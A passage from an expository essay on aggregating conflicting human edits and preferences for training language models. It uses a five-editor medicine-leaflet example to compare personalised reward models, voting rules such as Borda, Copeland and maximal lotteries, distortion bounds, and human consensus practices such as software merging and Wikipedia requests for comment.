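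Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore didn't test predictions for new people.

### Few edits per person

An editor who has corrected three drafts gives a separate model little to learn from. The usual reply is that the model can learn most things from other people, as LoRe does, and Kang has worked out when this is enough. As in LoRe, person *i*'s reward is a weighted sum of shared features, with weights λ_i. Suppose a system has learned the features slightly wrongly, and let *g* be the error for a given text. Person *i*'s choices can reveal the error only if λ_i·*g* is not zero. The condition is that the average

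$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\lambda_i\cdot g)^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[g^{\top}Gg\bigr],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda_i\lambda_i^{\top}\bigr]$$

over people and texts must stay above zero for every error that would change somebody's best answer.

Suppose the features are full information and brevity, and every editor weighs them equally. An error that adds 1 to the first feature and subtracts 1 from the second changes each editor's reward by ½ − ½ = 0. No amount of data from these editors would reveal the error, and a new editor who cares only about brevity would get poor results. If half the editors cared only about information and half only about brevity, the average size of the change would be 1, and the data would reveal the error.

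Kang proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the fastest possible learning, under some technical assumptions that include a clear gap between each person's best answer and the next best. If the condition holds, a simple method's total shortfall stays below a fixed limit however long it runs; otherwise, the shortfall grows at least logarithmically for every method in a broad class. Disagreement between editors is therefore useful, and hiring more editors with the same tastes adds little. But a developer can't easily check the condition in advance, because the true features are unknown.

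When a person has made few edits, another option is to guess their wishes from their age, nationality or job. Xu and Jurgens warn against this because a difference between group averages doesn't show what a given member thinks, and such predictions may reproduce stereotypes. Guessing this way also requires collecting sensitive information, which the LeWiDi results only weakly justify.

### When there can be only one text

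A printed leaflet has one wording for everybody, and a hospital needs one policy on when to call a doctor. The people who edit a leaflet aren't its readers. A model of editor 2 predicts what editor 2 would write, but a developer can't use it to decide which editor's leaflet a particular patient should receive. The case for separate models is much stronger for emails or private notes, where the editor is the person who will use the text. Separate models will also copy each editor's habitual mistakes.

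Even a developer who wants only one model may need to know who gave which feedback. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) define the best single model as the one that maximizes average reward across types of people minus a penalty for differing from the old model. They prove that nobody can learn this model from anonymous choices, even with unlimited data.

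A small example shows why. In one population, everyone chooses a longer leaflet over a shorter one 53% of the time. In another, three quarters of people choose it 70% of the time, and the rest only 2% of the time. Anonymous data look the same in both cases, because 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.53. But in the usual model of choice, the difference in reward is the log-odds of choosing the longer leaflet. The average difference is

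$$\ln\frac{0.53}{0.47}=0.12\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.75\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30}+0.25\ln\frac{0.02}{0.98}=-0.34$$

so the longer leaflet is better for the first population and worse for the second.

Standard preference training on anonymous choices ranks outputs by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an output to a randomly chosen rival. Shirali and colleagues show that this can favour mediocre compromises. In their example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But people choose the medium summary over either rival 50.3% of the time, so training favours it. The ranking can also depend on which rivals people saw. Using answers to 1,519 survey questions, they calculated that changing the mix of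 rivals could alter the ranking in 20% of cases.

Knowing that two choices came from the same person helps, even if nothing else is known about that person. In the first leaflet population, 28% of people asked twice would choose the longer version both times. In the second, 37% would, because the same people keep choosing it. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of choices to estimate how much people differ and to correct the training objective, which brings the result closer to the best single model.

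Exact learning is possible if every type of person judges every pair of outputs. But with more than three types, any loss function that trains the model directly and finds the right answer must provably ignore all pairs on which the types disagree. This result led to a proposal to use separate models as an intermediate step, by training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the average to relabel the data for a single shared model.

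Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that an average reward isn't a neutral choice, and a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Strength of feeling is also hard to estimate from choices. In the example, the quarter who choose the longer leaflet only 2% of the time count heavily because they are so consistent, but a person can be consistent about something that matters little to them. Still, recording who made each edit takes almost no effort, and a developer who deletes the names can't recover them later.

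### Predicted juries

A system can also predict each person's judgement separately and then combine the predictions. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose the make-up of a jury by assigning seats to people with particular characteristics, for example two pharmacists and three patients for a leaflet. A model predicts how each person in the data would judge a new item. The system repeatedly draws people to fill the seats, averages their predicted judgements in each draw, and takes the median of those averages.

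*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) combines juries with LoRe's personal rewards. A language model writes several candidate answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When public values change, developers fit weights for new jurors and keep the shared components. Freedman also proposes dropping older jurors. If values move by at most δ per period and the jury includes people from the last ω periods, out-of-date views add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the gap between the jury and the current population, or 2δ for five periods. Including fewer periods reduces this error but leaves fewer jurors, who may represent the population less well.

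Freedman tried the method with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, who gave different weights to six moral concerns such as care, equality and authority. Juries of 30 chose among answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all jurors came from one century, the most frequent winner was the same under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, but when juries mixed centuries, this happened for only one question of three. On marriage, one answer won most often under two rules and another under the other two. Under one of the rules, the most frequent winner came first in only 41% of 200 random juries, so the result often depended on who was drawn. Freedman set the centuries' values by hand, so the experiment illustrates the method but can't show how real people would vote.

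Explicit juries let outsiders see who voted for what, which is impossible when one reward model is trained on everyone's feedback. But accurate predictions also reproduce the editors' disagreements. If five perfect models of the leaflet's editors voted by counting edits, the unedited draft would still beat 111.

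## The view that combining edits is a vote and needs a chosen rule

Even with a perfect model of each editor, a developer who needs one leaflet has to turn five preferences into one result. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, calls a procedure for doing this a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that a developer who fits one reward model to the judgements of people who disagree has applied such a rule, even if it looks like ordinary statistics. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* extends the point to loss functions in general. Taking the median text and keeping the majority edits are two other voting rules. On this view, developers should choose the rule deliberately and be ready to defend its properties.

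Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) add a political argument in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. A small number of people make most of the important choices in AI development, and they usually combine other people's conflicting preferences implicitly or not at all. If developers state their rule for combining preferences, outsiders can at least object to it.

Social choice theorists call the desirable properties of a rule axioms. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some modest axioms can't all hold together. Suppose people may rank three or more texts in any order, and a rule has to turn their rankings into one collective ranking. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

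- If everyone prefers one text to another, it also comes higher in the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two texts depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

So every rule fails at least one requirement. For example, deciding each pair of texts by majority vote meets all three conditions but doesn't always produce a ranking.

### Axioms for combining labels

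In *Collective Annotation of Linguistic Resources*, Endriss and Fernández examine which of the standard axioms make sense for labelling. They keep the axiom that a rule should treat annotators alike, at least when nobody knows who is more skilled. They reject the axiom that the answer for one item should depend only on the labels for that item, because a person's other labels reveal their habits. For example, a "yes" carries little information if the annotator answers "yes" to nearly every item.

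Their bias-correcting rules therefore give more weight to a person's rarer answers. For edits, a change counts for more if it comes from someone who changes little. But the exact formula matters a great deal. If we treat each leaflet edit as a yes-or-no question, with an untouched passage as a "no", then editors 1, 4 and 5 say yes to edit A, and editors 2 and 3 say no.

Two formulas can both treat the editors alike and correct for their habits, yet produce different training targets. The first weights an answer by how often the same editor gave the opposite answer. On edit A, editor 1's yes has a weight of 2/3, the yeses of editors 4 and 5 have no weight because they always say yes, and the two noes have a weight of 1/3 each. This is a tie, which Endriss and Fernández break in favour of "no". The same happens with B and C, so the target is the unedited draft. The second formula starts with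 a weight of 1, adds the share of the whole group's answers that match the given answer, and subtracts the same share for the individual editor. The yes side then wins by 2.47 to 1.47 on every edit, so the target is 111, the draft with all three edits.

Endriss and Fernández tested their rules on the same kind of task as Paun and Simpson, with ten people's judgements on each of 800 pairs of sentences. A majority vote with random tie-breaking matched the expert answers for 89.7% of pairs, and three bias-correcting rules scored between 90.8% and 91.5%. But a majority vote that always broke ties towards "no" scored 91.9%, so the improvement may come mostly from how the 65 ties were settled. The best result, 92.5%, came from a rule that settles the clearest items first and then drops annotators who disagree with more than 15 of the settled answers. The same rule scored 86.6% when it dropped annotators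 for any disagreement.

### The rule inside a reward model

Developers usually train reward models by assuming that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which each text *y* has a reward *r*(*y*) and a person prefers *y* to *z* with probability σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)). If people disagree, no single set of rewards describes them all, but the fitting procedure still returns one.

To find out which texts it favours, take a pool of *m* texts and suppose that people compare every pair equally often. Let *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) be the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*, counting ties as half. An unrestricted reward model can give each text any reward it likes, and training minimises

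$$L(r)=-\sum_{y\ne z}P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\bigl(r(y)-r(z)\bigr)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{z\ne y}\sigma\bigl(r(y)-r(z)\bigr)=\sum_{z\ne y}P(y\succ z)=(m-1)\,\mathrm{Borda}(y)$$

Here Borda(*y*) is the Borda score of *y* against the rest of the pool. Adding σ(0) = ½ to both sides, as if *y* had also been compared with itself, turns the left side into *F*(*r*(*y*)), where *F*(*t*) is the sum of σ(*t* − *r*(*z*)) over the whole pool. *F* is the same for every text and rises with *t*, so a text has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

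Many developers first take the majority choice for each pair and train only on that. A preference share of 60% then becomes 100%, and a text's score becomes the share of rivals it beats by majority, which is the Copeland rule. The rewards may grow without limit because some texts never lose, but developers normally add a penalty on large rewards. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an equation for the penalised rewards which implies that they rank texts in the same order as their average win rates.

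The two rules can choose different texts. Suppose three people rank X above Y above Z, and two rank Y above Z above X. X beats each rival by three votes to two, so Copeland picks X. Borda picks Y, which scores 0.7 to X's 0.6 because everyone prefers Y to Z. Borda favors texts that most people find acceptable against most rivals, while Copeland doesn't count the size of each majority. Developers who use majority labels to clean up noisy data change the voting rule, perhaps without noticing.

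A further problem is that real reward models can't give every text an independent reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that if rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, training can rank a text above one that every annotator prefers to it. Suppose the reward can depend only on length, and must either rise or fall steadily with it. Everyone prefers a 50-word leaflet to a 55-word one with five words of padding, and prefers a 150-word leaflet to both. The comparisons with the long leaflet dominate training because the differences in length are much larger, so the model learns that longer is better and ranks the padded leaflet above the 50-word one.

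### Comparing edited texts with one another

A vote needs people's preferences among all the candidates, but the leaflet's edits supply only five pairs, each ranking an edit above the draft. A reward model fitted to those pairs, with a penalty on large rewards, would put 111 first, but only because two editors wrote it, so the penalty holds back its reward less. If editor 5 had submitted 100 instead, 100 would come first. The reward model is in effect taking a plurality vote, in which the text with the most authors wins.

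The developer could ask the editors for the missing comparisons. The draft and the four different edited texts make ten pairs, so five editors would have to give 50 judgements in total about a sixteen-word text.

Alternatively, the developer can assume that people prefer whatever is closer to their own version. *Iterative Deliberation via Metric Aggregation* (2021) describes a general model of this kind by Bulteau and colleagues, in which each person submits an ideal point and ranks everything else by its distance from that point. One edited text then yields a complete ranking. The leaflet's version of Anscombe's paradox rests on the same strong assumption. With A, B and C counted as one edit each, the votes are:

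| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Indifferent | Share for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 against 111 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 111 against 100 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 100 against 000 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 100 against 010 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |

The results for 010 and 001 follow the same pattern. The draft beats 111, 111 beats 100, and 100 beats the draft. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each editor ranks the texts consistently. This can't happen if the texts differ in only one respect, such as length, because the median editor's favourite then beats every other text. *How Many Freemasons Are There?* (2020) notes that with two dimensions there may be no Condorcet winner (an option that beats every other by majority).

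It is unclear how common such cycles are among people who edit texts. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of a language-model benchmark. The voters there were measures such as accuracy and running time, which often conflict, and a subject counted if any one of many combinations of three measures produced a cycle. The result shows that cycles are easy to find by searching for them, but it is weak evidence about editors.

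Borda scores always give a ranking. The text 111 has a 0.4 share against the draft and 0.6 against each of the three single-edit texts, so its Borda score is the average, 0.55. Each single-edit text scores 0.50 and the draft scores 0.45. An unrestricted Bradley-Terry model fitted to these shares gives rewards of about 0.16 for 111, 0 for each single-edit text and −0.16 for the draft. It predicts that 58% of people prefer 111 to the draft, but only 40% do. Assigning one reward to each text cannot reproduce a cycle, so the model must get at least one comparison wrong.

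The final result also depends on the old model. Training multiplies each text's probability under the old model by a factor proportional to *e*^{*r*/β}. Suppose the old model writes the draft 60% of the time and each of the other four texts 10% of the time, and β is 0.2. After training, the model still writes the draft most often, 34% of the time compared with 28% for 111, even though the draft has the lowest score.

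### Near-copies in the pool

Suppose the pool contains three nearly identical versions of the draft instead of one. The editors' preferences haven't changed, but 111 is now compared with the draft, its strongest rival, three times, and its score falls to 0.50. The single-edit texts beat the draft, so they rise to 0.53 and rank first. Copeland scores change in the same way. Social choice theorists call such near-copies clones, and a rule that reorders the other texts when clones are added breaks Arrow's condition that the order of two texts should depend only on how people rank those two.

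Clones are likely in practice. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model often words one answer in many ways, so the number of versions in the data may reflect how developers sampled the model more than what people want. Editing also creates clones, because an editor who corrects only a comma adds a near-copy of the draft. Someone could also add near-copies on purpose, much as editors can exaggerate their wishes under averaging. The pool affects the result even without clones. If the developer adds the three combinations that nobody wrote, 110, 101 and 011, each ties with 111 at 0.57.

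Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to texts from crowded regions. The weight *w*(*y*) of a text is the share of all possible texts that lie closer to it than to anything else in the pool, with ties split equally. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{y\ne z}w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\bigl(r(y)-r(z)\bigr)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

where λ sets the penalty on large rewards. The leaflet has eight possible texts. The unwritten text 110 is equally close to 111, 100 and 010, so each of these gets a third of it. This gives 111 a weight of 0.25, each single-edit text about 0.21 and the draft 0.125. Three copies of the draft would share that 0.125 between them, and the weighted win rates would stay at 0.55 for 111 and 0.49 for the single-edit texts.

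Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to near-copies and the standard method isn't. Under the weighted method, a new text changes the rewards as little as desired if it is close enough to an existing one. They also tested both methods on answers to the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward until near-copies were added to the data, and then art overtook it. With the weighted method, the rewards for the three topics barely changed. Procaccia and colleagues built the example to illustrate the problem, and they say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause it in real data.

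The guarantee also assumes that people value similar texts similarly. This is often false when similarity is measured by edit distance. Changing "one tablet" to "ten tablets" changes only a few characters, so the method could treat a dangerous leaflet as a near-copy of a safe one. A measure based on meaning would probably work better, but then the developer's choice of measure affects the outcome of the vote.

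### Lotteries over texts

When majorities form a cycle, any single winner loses to some other text. One response is to choose a lottery, a set of probabilities over the texts. A maximal lottery *p* is one that no other lottery *q* beats on average:

$$\sum_{y,z}p(y)\,q(z)\,\bigl[P(y\succ z)-P(z\succ y)\bigr]\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every } q$$

*Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) presents the rule as a game in which two players each choose a lottery and draw an option from it. Each wants to draw an option that voters prefer to the other player's. A maximal lottery is the best strategy against an opponent who plays equally well. If a Condorcet winner exists, a maximal lottery always picks it.

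The leaflet's cycle works like rock, paper, scissors, so a maximal lottery gives a probability of 1/3 each to the draft, to 111, and to the three single-edit texts combined. A third of the leaflets would therefore come out unedited, although all five editors changed the draft. Pooled training would never produce the draft if it matched the editors perfectly. The lottery has attractive axioms, but treating closeness as preference leads to a poor result here.

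Exact copies do no harm, because they share the original's probability. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) notes that maximal lotteries satisfy an even stronger condition. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change the lottery. Majority voting ignores how strongly people prefer one version to another, so if everyone slightly prefers a copy with an extra comma, it beats the original unanimously.

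The lottery can also change abruptly when the group changes. If editor 5 drops out, the draft beats 111 by three votes to one and the other contests in the cycle are ties. The probability of 111 then falls from 1/3 to zero, whereas pooled training would only reduce it from 0.4 to 0.25. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes the same sensitivity to slight shifts in the mix of language groups among users. It proposes choosing the lottery with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible mixes.

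Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea to whole language models. Developers don't fit a reward for each text. They train the model to do as well as possible against the rival model that people would most often prefer to it:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where *P*(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a person prefers an output of π to one of π′. In practice, the model trains against versions of itself, with the usual penalty for straying from the old model.

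### Welfare lost when people only compare

Votes show which text people prefer but not by how much, so they can hide which text is better on average, as in the earlier example of two populations with the same 53% preference for a longer leaflet. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how large the resulting loss can be in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

They assume that each text gives each person a utility between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers *y* to *z* with probability σ(η[*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*)]). The constant η measures how reliably people choose what they like better. When the utilities of two texts differ by 1, the maximum, people choose the better text 73% of the time if η is 1, and 98% of the time if η is 4. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A perfect method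 has a distortion of 1. The table gives the results for large η.

| Method | Free choice of output | Must stay near the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model or direct preference optimisation | At least about η, at most of order η² | At least exponential in η |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Lower limit for any method with one comparison per person | About η/2 | About η/2 |

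For some ways of choosing the pairs, the standard methods have no upper limit at all when they must stay near the old model.

The proof for maximal lotteries is short. Let *f*(*d*) = 2σ(η*d*) − 1, the expected margin of votes when utilities differ by *d*. If *f* were a straight line, average votes would reveal average utilities exactly and nothing would be lost. The curve bends, but for *d* between 0 and 1 it stays below a line of slope η/2 and above a line of slope *t* = 2σ(η) − 1. It follows that for any utilities *u* and *v* between 0 and 1,

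$$f(u-v)\ \le\ \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,u-t\,v$$

Let *u* be a person's utility from the lottery and *v* their utility from the best text. The lottery doesn't lose to the best text on average, so the average of *f*(*u* − *v*) is at least zero. Writing *W* for average utility, we get

$$\frac{W_{\text{best}}}{W_{\text{lottery}}}\ \le\ \frac{\eta}{2t}=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

The limit is 1.08 when η is 1 and 2.07 when η is 4. The limit grows very large when people choose almost without error, because their choices then carry almost no information about how strongly they feel.

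The maximal lottery has a better worst case than Borda, but it can still do worse in a particular case. Suppose each editor's utility starts at 1 and falls by a third for every edit between the leaflet and their own version. The text with the highest Borda score, 111, then has an average utility of 0.60, while the maximal lottery averages 0.49.

A method can also do well on average and still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that gives people different lotteries according to the groups they belong to, and compared it with Nash learning. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison from each person in the training data. They also had a language model play sixteen kinds of people and rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The figures below are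 the average distortion for the worst-served group.

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lotteries by group | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one lottery for all | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With coffee, the worst-served group did better under a random choice than under Nash learning, which raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. On the answers, a random choice did much worse, partly because two of the six were factually wrong. These findings support using information about people when the system can vary its output, but they don't help with a printed leaflet. The ratings of the answers were synthetic.

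### Protecting the worst-off

Some rules give priority to whoever is least satisfied. The simplest picks the text whose least satisfied reader is as satisfied as possible. In the leaflet, this rule excludes the draft, which is three edits from the version of editors 4 and 5. It leaves a four-way tie between 111 and the three single-edit texts, each of which is at most two edits from any editor's version. The text 111 wins if the developer then picks the one with the fewest editors two edits away.

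A lottery can do better on average. If the developer tosses a coin to choose between 111 and the draft, every editor is on average 1.5 edits from the result. But each patient reads only one leaflet, so equal averages may not help a patient who gets the wrong one.

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a less extreme rule, which maximises total welfare while keeping each person above a chosen floor. They prove that this is equivalent to a weighted sum in which people who would otherwise fall below the floor get extra weight. In their language-model data, maximising total welfare alone left some people worse off than random choices would have. Adding a floor removed those losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

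Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply the same concern to collecting feedback. A developer has AI-generated guesses of everyone's preferences and can afford to replace only some of them with people's own answers. Let *u_i* measure how accurately the training data represent person *i*. The method chooses questions to maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(u_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

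where *w_i* is the person's weight and ε is a small constant. When ρ is 1, only the weighted average matters. Lower values favour people whom the data represent badly. At the setting in the main experiments (ρ = −5, ε = 0.5), the same improvement counts about nine times as much for a person at 0.4 as for one at 0.8.

With this setting and double weight for a chosen group, Ding and colleagues trained a language model on true labels for 20% of the comparisons and AI-generated labels for the rest. This closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predicting preferences between training only on AI-generated labels and training only on true ones. The people were synthetic profiles, so the gain may differ in size with real annotators.

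Protecting the worst-off requires knowing how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish a population that is indifferent between two texts from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Two can be enough under some conditions.

### When the axioms conflict

The rules give different answers for the same five editors:

| Rule | Result for the leaflet | In its favour | Against it |
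|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 111, or a single-edit text if the draft has near-copies | Always gives a ranking and favours widely acceptable texts | Reacts to clones and can pass over a Condorcet winner |
| Copeland | 111, with the same weakness | Picks a Condorcet winner if there is one | Reacts to clones and ignores the size of majorities |
| Maximal lottery | The draft, 111 or a single-edit text, each a third of the time | Ignores exact copies and has the lowest worst-case distortion | Gives no single text and can change abruptly |
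| Best for the worst-off | 111 or a single-edit text | Leaves nobody three edits away | Can overrule a large majority for one person |

A sceptic can object that people who disagree about the leaflet may disagree just as much about the axioms, and no theorem settles which axiom to give up. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one response has a utility of 2 for everybody, while another has a utility of 3 for half the people and 1 for the rest. The averages are equal, but multiplying the utilities favours the first. Whether equality should count is a moral question. A developer who can work out each rule's result in advance could also pick the rule that gives the result they want. For example, someone who likes the draft would propose a straight vote between it and 111, while someone who likes 111 would propose Borda.

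The usual reply is that developers can't avoid the judgement by refusing to choose. Wojtowicz and colleagues concede that weights and welfare floors give power to whoever sets them, but ordinary pooled training already sets weights through the choice of annotators. They leave open who should decide. Bachmann and colleagues want the public to settle questions about weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone would still have to choose the council's voting rule, although people may find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whom it will favour.

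I would be wrong to treat all the axioms as equally contested, however.

Developers can use social choice theory to rule out, or at least be wary of, methods that few people would defend. One such method ranks a text below another that everyone likes less. Another changes its result when someone adds a copy of the draft with an extra comma. The theory doesn't settle which of the remaining rules is best. Its axioms also matter less for plain errors, because a fair vote still produces a misspelling if three of five editors write "recieve".

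For edits, the assumption about closeness may matter more than the choice of rule. If editor 1 would in fact prefer 111 to the draft, the cycle disappears, and Borda, Copeland and the maximal lottery all choose 111, no matter how many copies of the draft are in the pool.

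## The view that editors should settle the conflict themselves

On this view, the people who edited a draft should look at one another's changes and agree on a text before the model trains on it. The result of every vote on the leaflet depends on whether editor 1 would accept 111, and a developer could find out by showing editor 1 the text.

The main argument for this view is that editors can explain their edits. A pharmacist can explain why patients should take this medicine with food, and the other editors may then want to include the advice too. Two editors who wrote "with food" and two who wrote "with a meal" would probably agree on one phrase within seconds, while counting their edits would produce a tie. Editors can also find wording that none of them had proposed. If one thinks "safe" is too strong and another thinks "safe for most adults" is too vague, they might agree to list the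 people who shouldn't take the medicine. A formula applied afterwards has only the edits, so it can't determine why someone made a change or what they would accept instead.

### What software can merge

Programmers already combine people's changes to shared documents with software that does a three-way merge, which compares two edited copies with the version they both started from. If only one person changed a passage, the software keeps the change. If both made the same change, it keeps it once. If they changed the same passage in different ways, it reports a conflict and leaves the choice to a person.

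Suppose editor 2 adds "with food" after "Take it twice a day", and a colleague adds "with a meal" in the same place. Three-way merge reports a conflict. Editors such as Google Docs can't stop to ask, because people are typing at the same time and every screen has to end up with the same text. They use operational transformation, which adjusts the position of each incoming change to allow for changes already made. Counting words from zero, both phrases go in at position 5:

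1. Editor 2's copy already contains "with food" when the colleague's change arrives, so the program moves "with a meal" two words along, to position 7.
2. The colleague's copy already contains "with a meal" when editor 2's change arrives. A tie-breaking rule puts editor 2 first, so "with food" goes in at position 5 and pushes the other phrase along.
3. Both copies now read "Take it twice a day with food with a meal."

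Conflict-free replicated data types instead get the same kind of result by giving each character a permanent identifier. Each change refers to a particular character, so the change's position never needs adjusting. When two people insert text at the same point, the identifiers determine the order.

Both methods aim at convergence, which means any two copies that have received the same changes contain the same text, in whatever order the changes arrived. Gentle and Kleppmann (2024) point out in *Collaborative Text Editing with Eg-walker* that any fixed function of the set of changes would achieve this. Even a program that always produced a blank page would converge, so convergence doesn't guarantee that anyone wants the resulting leaflet.

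The merged text may not even be readable. In *The Art of the Fugue*, Weidner and Kleppmann (2023) give an example in which one person adds "eggs" to a shopping list while another adds "bread", and the merged list contains "ebrgegasd". They found that almost all the existing methods they surveyed could mix up passages in a similar way. Their method keeps each person's passage together, but it would still include both passages.

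Software can also miss a conflict. In the tablet leaflet, two editors each raised a different dose to two tablets and the daily total to three. If the numbers are on well-separated lines, three-way merge accepts all these changes without a warning. The doses in the merged leaflet then add up to four tablets a day, but the stated total is three. *Time-position characterization of conflicts* (Nguyen and Ignat, 2020) distinguishes syntactic conflicts, which merging programs generally resolve, from semantic conflicts like this one, which they don't.

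Nguyen and Ignat also studied 108 documents that small groups of engineering students had written together. The students seldom edited nearby passages at about the same time, but when they did, a real conflict was likely. Editors who each correct the same whole draft will probably have more conflicts to settle, because they can't divide up the work as people who write together can.

### Disputes on Wikipedia

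Wikipedia provides the largest body of evidence on people settling edits among themselves. Its rules tell editors to decide by consensus, which means answering one another's objections and not just counting votes. Editors first discuss a disputed change on the article's talk page, and they can tag the article to warn readers about the dispute. If the discussion fails, they can ask a volunteer to mediate, but *I Beg to Differ* (2021) notes that they must first show recent and extensive discussion. Sometimes editors instead keep undoing each other's changes in what is called an edit war. Wikipedia forbids anyone to undo other people's work on a page more than three times in 24 hours.

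Editors can also publish a request for comment, which invites the wider community to join the discussion. Someone who didn't take part, usually an experienced editor, then summarizes the discussion and announces the outcome. A program removes the request from the list of requests after 30days, whether or not anyone has settled the dispute.

Jane Im, Amy Zhang and two colleagues analysed requests made between 2011 and 2017 and interviewed ten of the people who most often closed them. Im (2018) published the data, which cover 7,316 requests, as *rfc.sql*. According to MIT CSAIL's *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, 57% of the requests ended with a formal decision and about a third ended without a resolution. In the remaining tenth or so, the participants agreed so clearly that nobody needed to announce a decision. Requests failed because the opening question was unclear or biased,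 bickering made the discussion too long to read, or too few outsiders were interested.

The one-in-three failure rate comes from disputes that editors had already failed to settle on a talk page, so the rate for ordinary disagreements is probably much lower. But Wikipedia's editors are volunteers who care about the articles, and people paid to correct drafts might give up sooner.

Some discussions also take years. *There is No Deadline* (2012) lists talk pages where the discussion grew slowly, including one about pi that ran from December 2002 to October 2009. These are extreme cases, but a developer who needs a training target by a certain date has to plan for discussions that don't finish in time.

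Any procedure that relies on agreement therefore needs a fallback. When a Wikipedia discussion ends without consensus, the article usually keeps its earlier wording. For the leaflet, the earlier wording is the draft, which all five editors changed. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) describes a similar practice on Wikidata, a shared database of facts, where an uninvolved editor may close a discussion and leave the issue unresolved. A developer could instead leave disputed passages out of the training data, or settle them by a vote. But editors who know there will be a vote and expect to win it have less reason to compromise.

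Clear procedures might prevent some failures. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) examines proposed changes to open-source software that nobody accepted or rejected. Some had stalled because of an unresolved decision rather than unfinished programming work. The paper advises project leaders to say what a change needs to be accepted, and to record a short decision with the reason.

### Working from someone else's text

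In a cheaper procedure, the editors don't discuss their edits. Each editor starts from the previous editor's text and can keep, change or undo what is there. Two groups of researchers have compared this with having editors work independently.

The first comparison comes from Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help with research. For *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*, Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues ran two versions of a project to transcribe letters by 19th-century American opponents of slavery. In one version, volunteers worked alone. In the other, they could open earlier volunteers' transcriptions of each line and then submit one unchanged, edit it or type their own. In both versions, a program used a word-by-word vote like ROVER's to combine the transcriptions of each line. A line was finished when an average of at least three people agreed on each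 word.

Blickhan and colleagues checked 19 pages against an expert's transcription. On 14 pages, volunteers who saw earlier work were more accurate than those who worked alone. They were less accurate on four pages and equally accurate on one. The difference was statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.02), but only just significant on the more usual two-sided test. The volunteers who worked alone did much worse on three pages. Many had skipped difficult handwriting on two of these, and a technical fault had lost their work on the third. The advantage remained after the researchers removed all three pages.

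The group that saw earlier work also transcribed 31% more lines, with slightly fewer registered volunteers. It finished its letters in about nine months, when the other group was less than half done. Zooniverse then moved the whole project to the shared version.

The comparison wasn't completely fair. Zooniverse assigned registered volunteers to one version or the other, but everyone who hadn't logged in used the version for working alone. The rule for finishing a line also favoured the shared version. Volunteers who opened the list of earlier transcriptions submitted one unchanged about 80% of the time, and each of these submissions counted as agreement. Three people who type the same words independently provide better evidence than one who types them and two who accept them. So the shared version was faster partly because it accepted weaker evidence, although its accuracy didn't suffer.

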